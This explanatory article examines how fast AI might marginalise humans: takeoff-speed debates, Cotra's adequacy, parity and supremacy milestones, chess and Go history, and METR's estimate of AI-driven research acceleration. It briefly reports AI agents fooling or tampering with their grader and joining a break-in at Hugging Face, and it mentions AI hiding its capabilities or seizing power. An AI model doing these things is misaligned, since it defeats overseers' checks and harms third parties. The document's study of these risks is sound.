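# Gradual or sudden: how fast AI could marginalise humans, and whether a period of parity is possible

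## What marginalisation, speed and parity mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program that does mental work people would otherwise do, such as writing, calculating, recognising images or planning. For decades, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what would happen to people if AI came to do most of this work better and more cheaply. One possible outcome is marginalisation, in which humans lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government. Some writers expect this change to take days or months, while others expect it to take decades or longer. They also disagree about whether humans and AI systems could stay roughly level for long before one side pulled far ahead.

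An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps on its own, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, so things can go well or badly for it. A system could in principle have either great capability or subjective experience without the other. Nobody has settled whether any existing AI system has experiences. A brain emulation, or upload, is another candidate for a digital mind, though none exists yet. It would be a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would.

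Humans could be marginalised without anyone dying. In a hypothetical country, machines do nearly all the work and citizens live on dividends or state payments. They are healthy, have more to spend than their grandparents had, and still vote. But no employer needs them, the government raises little tax from their wages, and AI systems draft the laws and write most of what people read. If the payments stopped, these citizens would have little to bargain with. This situation could result from a seizure of power or from gradual disempowerment, a step-by-step replacement that nobody coordinates.

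### Duration, continuity and notice

Takeoff usually means the transition from AI that roughly matches humans to AI that far exceeds them. People who argue over whether takeoff will be "fast" or "slow" often mean different things. Some mean how many months or years the transition takes. Others mean whether each system improves modestly on the last or one discovery carries AI from well below human level to well above it. Still others care most about whether people would see the change coming while they could still act. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two. For example, decades of slow adoption could follow a single breakthrough, and a series of modest improvements could complete the transition within a year.

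Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff speeds, gave an example of a smooth but fast change on the blog Planned Obsolescence, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. Training a large model takes far more compute (processing power) than running it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Davidson estimated that the compute used to train GPT-4 could run it on about 300,000 tasks at once. He assumed that each new generation would be ten times larger and train on ten times more data, which would raise the number to tens of millions after two generations. If that later model were as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, the research staff would grow about 100,000-fold, from hundreds to tens of millions, without any sudden jump in model quality. Davidson's best guess was that AI would then go from expert level to being able to overthrow humanity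 in less than a year. That guess depends on how much the additional researchers would speed up research, which can't be determined from their number alone.

How much notice people get is harder to pin down, because it depends on how well they can measure AI's abilities. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it climbs from 5 to 15, a minor journal prints a paper about progress on some benchmark. In the year it climbs from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the growth rate is the same. Alexander also reports two reasons why the warning might never show up in economic statistics. Regulators can keep useful but imperfect products off the market, and an AI system with hostile aims might hide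 how capable it had become.

### Level on what measure, and for how long

Parity is a state in which humans and AI systems are roughly level on a stated measure. The easiest measure to test is skill in a particular field, but each field has its own date of parity. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and nobody lost political influence as a result. For a whole sector of the economy, the researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed two milestones, adequacy and supremacy, which lie on either side of parity.

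AI's contribution to output depends on its skill, how many copies run, what they cost, and whether firms and regulators let them do the work, so it can lag skill by years. The number of AIs is hard to count, because ten thousand running copies of one model could be ten thousand individuals or just one, and their operator can start or stop them in minutes. Welfare capacity, meaning how much wellbeing or suffering a population can have, depends on whether AI systems have experiences at all. Without experiences, they would never reach parity on this measure, however many there were. But if one digital mind could feel far more than one human, digital minds would reach parity while they were still a small minority.

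The timing of humans' loss of power is the hardest to predict. Power rests on ownership, law and the control of force, and the people who own the machines could keep it long after the machines did most of the work. But an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control over all rivals, could seize power while most of the economy still ran on human labour.

A parity period is the time during which the ratio between the two sides stays within a stated band, for example between 1:10 and 10:1. The ratio has to change a hundredfold to cross that band. If it grows by a constant factor *g* each year, crossing the band takes ln 100 / ln *g* years.

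| Yearly growth of the ratio | Years from 1:10 to 10:1 | Years from 1:2 to 2:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 156 | 47 |
| 20% | 25 | 7.6 |
| Doubling | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Tripling | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Tenfold | 2.0 | 0.6 |

A period of parity can therefore last several generations only if AI gains on humans by just a few per cent a year, or if something holds the ratio between them steady once it is inside the parity band.

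### From Butler to Christiano

The idea that machines might displace people without killing them is older than the computer. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Samuel Butler, an English writer who spent four years in New Zealand, obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived there. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. Butler observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and concluded that humans were creating their own successors. He wrote that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off for it. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed, repair and reproduce them.

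Butler described a slow, continuous change that would take "ages" and advanced "day by day" as more people spent their lives tending machinery. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had already begun. On that reasoning, people could pass the point of no return without noticing. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the finance scholars Lo and Zhao (2026) have since modelled Butler's hope of kind treatment mathematically. They find that AI's dependence on humans can favour helpful AI, but only while people direct their support to the systems that help them, and that the effect can disappear as AI grows more autonomous.

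Predictions of much faster change came with the first computers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records that Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) proposed a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. The speed of the explosion depends on how long each round of design takes and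 how much each round gains, and Good gave no figure for either.

Those missing quantities were the main subject of a dispute in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts; "foom" was their word for a sudden burst of self-improvement. Yudkowsky noted that humans have enormously improved their science and tools without changing the brain that does the improving. An AI that could rewrite its own design would become a better designer with each gain. He compared it to an investor who starts reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. He argued that this process should either peter out or explode, because only a narrow range of diminishing returns would produce gradual growth that humans could keep up with. He also expected the gains to stay inside one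 system, since an improvement to one program's code is hard to transfer to a program with a different design.

Hanson answered that growth normally comes from dozens of interacting factors, some of which slow it, and that the total is nearly always a steady exponential with rare jumps. His favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system and used its own tools to make better ones. The team was widely admired in 1968 but lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. He estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario implied roughly sixty doublings of capability in about a week. Yudkowsky said that figure was not his and allowed for some years of build-up before the critical point, but held that his argument would still work if the foom took two years.

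Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the world would have warning. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year of a two-year foom, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

Humans could still be marginalised in Hanson's gradual future. In Yudkowsky's summary, many specialised AI systems trade with one another and the whole economy grows together, but existing people and companies may hold an ever smaller share. Yudkowsky thought humans in that economy would resemble "a country that no one can invest in". Later developments have weakened parts of both men's forecasts. Hanson expected brain emulations to come first, but machine learning has progressed much faster. Yudkowsky's claim that improvements stay local looks weaker now that developers use distillation,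 in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revived the gradual view in February 2018 and gave it a testable definition. As AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reports it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for those lasting months or years, so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could well be a moderate one in Bostrom's. AI Impacts also looked for past cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling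 over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one around the beginnings of agriculture, both in periods with very sparse records. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

An example from *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows that his definition is sensitive to small changes. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the total over six successive years is 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. The first one-year doubling is the last step. Output grew by a factor of 1.98 over the four years before it, so this takeoff narrowly fails to count as slow. If human output instead grows by 3% a year, the factor rises to 2.19 and the takeoff counts as slow, although AI output has followed the same curve.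 *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the word "slow" because people use it to mean smooth, and a smooth takeoff could well finish at an earlier date.

In late 2026 AI systems write software, work on open problems in mathematics and carry out long tasks as agents, often at the level of skilled professionals and sometimes in very large teams. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that in September it had roughly 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous unsolved question about the equations of fluid flow. They also describe a test at OpenAI the same year in which some 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People still have considerable influence over which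 AI systems are deployed, funded and copied, and they do much of the work of restoring systems after a failure.

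## How long humans and AI stay level in a single field

In many fields, people and AI do better together than either does alone for a time before AI overtakes people. *Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023), a post from the ACS research group, divides the history of a field into three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though AI may start to help a little. In the cyborg period, a team of humans and AI outperforms either alone because each has strengths the other lacks. In the AI period, AI alone does about as well as the team, and a human contributes almost nothing or makes things worse. The post placed alignment research (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend) in the human period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and chess and Go in the AI period. Some fields might skip the cyborg period, and others might never leave it.

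Kulveit argued in the comments that a human-AI team can do worse than the AI alone, because the human can reliably avoid this by accepting the AI's suggestions only in an idealised case. He imagined a human whose advice is much worse than the AI's 99.9% of the time, with no reliable way to identify the other 0.1%. Even if that person caught the one case in a thousand where they should overrule the AI, wrongly overruling it in 1% of the others would produce about ten bad corrections for each good one.

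Kulveit distinguishes the periods by how a project would best spend $1,000. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, it should be split between people and AI, even if the price of either changed about tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving even one dollar to a human makes the result worse. The tenfold condition keeps a brief dip in wages or chip prices from counting as a new period. Kulveit was unsure how to classify people who only tell a well-behaved AI what they want, since their feedback would stay valuable even in the AI period.

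Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, measures progress by output instead of spending. She asks how much output a sector would lose if all the humans stopped work, and how much if all the AI systems did. Until now, every major sector would have lost 100% without humans. A sector reaches adequacy when the loss from removing humans first drops below 100%, so that AI systems can barely keep producing by themselves. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the humans would. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would raise output.

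The two losses need not add up to 100%. Cotra's example is farming, which would produce nothing without people and would probably lose well over 90% of its yield without machinery. Those losses would add up to more than 190%, because a farmer and a tractor each make the other more productive. Every row in the table below except farming is invented. The loss without humans is the share of their joint output that machines could not produce alone, and the loss without machines is the share that humans could not produce alone.

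| Sector | Output together | Humans alone | Machines alone | Loss without humans | Loss without machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 100 | under 10 | 0 | 100% | over 90% |
| Each badly needs the other | 100 | 5 | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| They do separate jobs | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Either can do most of the work | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Supremacy | 100 | 5 | 110 | −10% | 95% |

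Parity in Cotra's sense is a poor guide to how much bargaining power human workers would have, which would differ greatly across the three middle rows even though all three are on the threshold of parity. If humans and AI badly need each other, a strike would stop nearly all the work. But an employer could dismiss all the humans and lose little output if either side can do most of the work alone.

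### Cotra's dates for AI research and AI production

Cotra applied the three milestones to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI production includes chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI systems. In April 2026 she thought AI research would stop within weeks if AI agents replaced all the humans doing it. She also wrote that she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that research adequacy had already arrived, and she expected it within a couple of years. This milestone could easily pass unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely keep it going.

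Cotra guessed on Planned Obsolescence that research parity would come a couple of years after adequacy. Supremacy would follow within another year, since AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), published by Redwood Research, gives her median dates as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Production parity would come later because AI systems would have to learn trades such as mining and chip manufacturing, and would need enough robots to practise them. Cotra thinks that at production supremacy, humans would be worse than useless for any physical goal with a clear result, such as launching something into space.

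Greenblatt's median dates are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also covers winning wars. He warns that the gap between two median dates overstates the likely wait between the events. Suppose one milestone follows another, and each step takes one year with probability 60% and ten years with probability 40%. The median date of the first milestone is year 1. Both steps take one year only 36% of the time, so the median date of the second is year 11. The medians are ten years apart, but the median and most likely wait between the milestones is one year. In Greenblatt's forecast, the medians for research parity and for AI that dominates top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but his median wait between them is only about 1.75 years.

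All these dates may already be too far in the future. In November 2026, Cotra took a new study of the AI company Anthropic as a sign that timelines are much shorter than most outside researchers had projected (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a slightly harder test than Cotra's research parity, yet they expect AI to pass it two to three years before her April date for parity.

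### Chess

Chess has gone further through these stages than almost any other field, and the dates of its results are known. Programs first played full games in the late 1950s, at about the level of a beginner. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, entered local tournaments and played at the level of an average club amateur. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game in 1988. Its successor, Deep Blue, won the 1997 match against Kasparov by 3½ to 2½.

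Kasparov then tried playing alongside computers. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer during the games. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The machines seem to have cancelled much of his advantage in calculation. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters with powerful machines entered, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. Kasparov credited the way they steered and compared the programs, and concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong player or a strong machine.

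The best chess programs were surpassing human players by late 2006, when Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, which would put the start of superhuman play around 2006 or later, well after Deep Blue's win. Getting from competent amateur play to better than the best human took 30 years if Deep Blue's win marks the end of that period, or about 39 if Deep Fritz's does.

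Chess ratings can also be used to estimate how long computers and the best humans stayed roughly level. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 10^(*d*/400) points for each point the opponent scores, with a draw worth half a point to each. A 400-point lead therefore means a score of 10:1, and going from losing 10:1 to winning 10:1 takes a gain of 800 points. AI Impacts puts a beginner at around 800 and the highest human rating on record at 2882. Climbing those 2,082 points in 49 years means gaining about 42 points a year. At that average pace, computers would need about 19 years to go from losing 10:1 against the best human to winning 10:1, and about 6 years to go from losing 2:1 to winning 2:1.

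The end of the cyborg period is harder to date, because people still disagree about whether it has ended. They disagree about correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers. One reader of *Cyborg Periods* pointed to an online discussion suggesting that teams of humans and computers were still stronger than computers alone. Another person replied that the evidence was thin. It rested partly on a 2016 interview and a chart from someone selling financial advice, and ratings for teams are hard to compare with ratings from tournaments between programs on equal hardware. The same person guessed that $1 million of extra computing would add more than the best human could. The first reader then asked for clear evidence that humans add nothing, since people often state this with confidence.

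Results alone may never settle whether a human still improves a team's play, because most top correspondence games end in draws and a slight improvement would rarely turn a draw into a win. Cotra grants that a human can draw against an AI opponent by following an AI partner's every move, but she points out that someone who wanted the most wins per dollar would leave the human out. By her measure and Kulveit's, humans can no longer compete at chess on skill, though they may still be able to if only results count, regardless of cost. The cyborg period lasted at least seven years if it is dated from the León match to the freestyle tournament.

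### Go and mathematics

Go has far more possible positions than chess, and computers mastered it later. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the time from beginner to superhuman level at more than thirty years, from before 1987 to 2017. Programs took most of that time to reach a decent amateur standard, around 2009. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. Programs therefore went from competent amateur to better than the best human in seven or eight years, compared with three or four decades in chess.

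*Cyborg Periods* lists Go among the fields that had a cyborg period, though at the highest level that period was probably very short. Before AlphaGo, programs were too weak to help a leading professional much. During the week of AlphaGo's match with Ke Jie, five leading professionals played it as a team, consulting on each move, and lost.

In 2022, Google's Minerva model solved about half the problems in a standard set of school mathematics competition questions, roughly the level of a competent amateur. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes later results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal standard, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, another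 DeepMind model scored 35, a gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Five students scored 42 that year, so the model was still behind the best humans.

By late 2026 AI systems were proving conjectures that specialists had worked on for decades. On well-stated problems, AI went from competent amateur to better than the best human in about four years. Research mathematicians also decide which questions deserve attention and build new theories. Nobody rates either skill, so it is much harder to say when AI matched mathematicians across all their work, or whether it has.

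AI crossed the range of human performance about as quickly on other tests with clear answers. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model then scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues report that models overtook the experts within roughly a year.

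| Field | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Club amateur, 1967 | Beyond the world champion, 1997–2006 | 30–39 |
| Go | Decent amateur, about 2009 | Beyond the top professionals, 2016–2017 | 7–8 |
| Image classification | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |
| Well-stated mathematical problems | Competent amateur, 2022 | Beyond the best specialists, 2026 | about 4 |
| Graduate science questions | 39%, against experts' 65% | Above the experts | about 1 |

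### Experiments on human-AI teams

The cyborg period depends on human-AI teams beating both the human and the AI working alone, which researchers can test directly. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains why they needed two comparisons. If a team beats the unaided human, that shows only that AI helps people. The team also has to beat the AI working alone to show a benefit from teamwork itself.

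Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams beat unaided humans by 0.64 but fell short of whichever partner was better alone by 0.23. These figures are Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in units of the typical spread of scores. Teams did better when the human was the stronger partner, while human involvement often lowered the score when the AI was stronger. Most of these experiments predate today's large language models, and Margondai and colleagues note that many used simple programs that sorted cases into categories.

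Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the figures, and the pooled result covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Teams beat unaided humans by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 70% of people working alone. But teams fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35 standard deviations, which puts the average team below about 64% of that partner's scores.

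The apparent increase in the shortfall between 2024 and 2026 doesn't show that teams are getting worse. The margin of error on the newer figure runs from 0.18 to 0.52, which includes the older figure, and the two analyses cover almost entirely different experiments. The newer analysis has a score for AI alone for only 171 of its 1,955 effects. It also leaves out work that has not yet passed peer review, so it probably misses many of the latest models.

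Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI raised people's scores most when it was better than they were. This is compatible with the result from 2024 because the comparisons are different. Someone who follows most of a stronger AI's advice will improve a lot and still do worse than the AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists several ways this happens: people reject correct advice that they don't understand, accept wrong advice because it sounds authoritative, and become less watchful after a run of accurate answers.

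These averages don't rule out cyborg periods, since they mix tasks at every stage. Teams did better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits Kasparov's view of the freestyle tournament. This is only a correlation, and the researchers who divided up the work may also have differed in other ways. Still, a cyborg period seems to depend partly on whether anyone has learned to combine humans and AI well, and there is little time to learn this if AI improves quickly.

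### Whether parity periods are getting shorter

In the fields above, the later crossings were much faster than the one in chess, but the ranges aren't equally wide. Go took less than a decade from competent amateur to champion, and over thirty years from beginner. The list also favours fast crossings, because a field in which AI started to improve recently can appear only if the crossing was quick. *Cyborg Periods* names global supply chains as a field that had been in a cyborg period for decades. Household work is another slow case. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 Stanford University report in which robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

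A measure that covers many tasks at once is less selective. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates how long the tasks that AI completes half the time take a human professional. Margondai and colleagues report that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a hundredfold rise, from tasks a tenth as long as people can manage to tasks ten times as long, takes 6.6 doublings, or just under four years. At the 3.5-month doubling time that Greenblatt reports for 2025, it takes just under two years. One analysis of METR's data found that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about a quarter as long as those it completes half the time, so reaching the same length at 80% reliability takes two more doublings, or about 14 months at the slower rate. Near-perfect reliability, which much unsupervised work requires, would take longer still.

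METR's tasks come mainly from software and research engineering, so they can't settle how quickly AI will improve at a whole job. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* argues that if each skill takes a long time to cross the human range, and different skills cross at different times, a general AI that combines them should also take a long time. It acknowledges that chess and Go may be poor guides to general AI, because faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in those games, whereas better algorithms or more data might drive it in general AI. AI has since crossed the human range quickly in some skills, which also weakens the premise that single skills cross slowly.

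Every game ends with an undisputed result, unlike most work, so a program can improve quickly by playing millions of games and learning from each. Greenblatt found a similar advantage in software that is easy and cheap to check, because AI agents can write their own tests and revise a program until it passes. He gave them two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. On a hard problem in AI research, where they had to find good ideas and choose which to pursue, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. That result was also easy to check, so ease of checking alone doesn't explain the difference. Greenblatt thinks this kind of judgement is improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out long tasks. AI can therefore reach supremacy in some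 of a profession's tasks while it is still short of parity in others.

Who is ahead also depends on the time allowed. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison, from a 2025 Stanford report, of AI agents and human experts on research engineering tasks. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents. A single date of parity for research engineering would hide that difference. Some skills have no agreed scale. *Superhuman isn't well specified* contrasts chess, where "superhuman" has a clear meaning, with persuasion, where success in a study may not carry over to ordinary life.

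Even a careful test of realistic work can overstate how close AI is to parity with humans. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals judge the results without knowing who produced them. They rated the best model of 2025 as good as or better than a human expert on just under half the tasks. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts soon after the benchmark appeared, but the economic effects remained small. The tasks come with clear instructions, while much of a real job is working out what needs doing.

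In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations. A chess program can play a million games overnight, but an AI system that books travel has to wait for customers with unusual trips, and some customers won't want it to learn on their bookings. If Narayanan is right, periods of parity in such work will last as long as it takes to gather that experience. AI research may be an exception, because AI companies can use their models in their own research.

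## How AI that improves AI could shorten the transition

Unlike improvement at chess, improvement at AI research can speed up AI's progress in every field, including AI research itself. I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 without quantifying it. Researchers have since found a way to express its strength as one number, and in late 2026 outside evaluators estimated how much faster one leading company was improving its models.

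### The software loop and the parameter r

Suppose an AI company has a fixed stock of chips and AI systems good enough to do its research. If the systems find better algorithms, training methods or data, the same chips can run more copies of an equally good system, or the same number of better ones. Either way, the company has more research capacity for finding the next improvement, without hiring anyone or adding hardware. A chip factory takes years to build, while a software improvement can take effect as soon as the company has retrained its models. Retraining still takes time, and when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added that delay to their forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, very fast takeoffs became less likely in its forecasts.

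Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each further one takes more effort. In a 2025 study for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a number, *r*, to compare the strength of the loop with that of diminishing returns. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done in the field doubles. Quality has doubled when the same performance takes half as much compute. They thought *r* was more likely than not to be above 1. Davidson's later modelling used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of about 1.2.

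The simplest case is *r* = 1. If the field has had 100 units of research so far, doubling quality takes another 100 units, and doubling it again takes another 200. But the AI systems work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second takes just as long. For other values of *r*, one doubling of quality requires cumulative input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last, and the AI systems do that research at twice the speed. Dividing by two gives the time each doubling takes compared with the one before:

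2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

With *r* = 1.2, this is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. With *r* = 0.8, it is about 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% more time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months and that *r* stays constant.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a hundredfold gain | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
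| 0.8 | 19% longer | 34 months | 40 years |
| 1 | the same | 20 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 15 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 9 months | 10 months |

The table shows that *r* has a modest effect at first and an enormous one later. For the first hundredfold gain, the length of the first doubling matters about as much as *r* does. If that doubling took a year instead of three months, every time in the table would be four times as long. No real technology would keep the same *r* through a millionfold gain, because software must eventually approach a limit of efficiency.

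Nobody knows *r* well enough to say which row is closest to the truth. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). They put a good deal of probability on values above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. The data are also poor, because researchers have very imperfect measures of how much research went into each field and how much better the software became. Even with perfect data, past progress might be a bad guide, since human researchers produced nearly all of it.

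### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR had staff working at Anthropic, which already used AI for much of its research, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

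The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

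*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, but thought causes other than AI had probably contributed more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

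OpenAI's data also suggest that progress has sped up. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly each predicts text it hasn't seen, before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This factor of seven can't be compared directly with METR's factor of two, because a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. OpenAI also measured the loss on a sample of its own code, so the trend might differ on other text.

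A faster trend doesn't prove that the loop is running. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tracks four measures of ability and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The gains from a new method like that could raise the pace for a year or two and then run out, whereas the loop should keep raising it for as long as *r* is high enough. A single year of faster progress fits both explanations, which is why METR's 80% matters more than its headline figure and why the redactions are a serious limitation.

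### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. A model's ability depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Cotra estimated that if software had been supplying between half and two thirds of the growth in effective compute, and training compute kept growing as before, software progress would have to run 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra widened the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

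Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human staff isn't growing any faster to compensate. Cotra guessed that after several months, AI would have to multiply researchers' work by about ten to sustain that pace. Anthropic employees' informal estimate was about twelve. Neither number is firm, but the two roughly agree, and Cotra didn't rely on the employees' impressions to get hers.

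Anthropic had earlier given a much higher threshold, estimating that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity boost it was then seeing. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's figures for its Mythos model, Greenblatt objected that researchers working about forty times faster would do much more than double the pace. The formula he uses there raises labour to the power 0.55, so a fortyfold increase makes software progress about 7.6 times as fast, even if the company gets no extra compute for experiments.

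In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop), Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Greenblatt himself had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many specialists had not expected the acceleration, since Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. But he concedes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration became clear only from the scores achieved by models that Anthropic was using internally.

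### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

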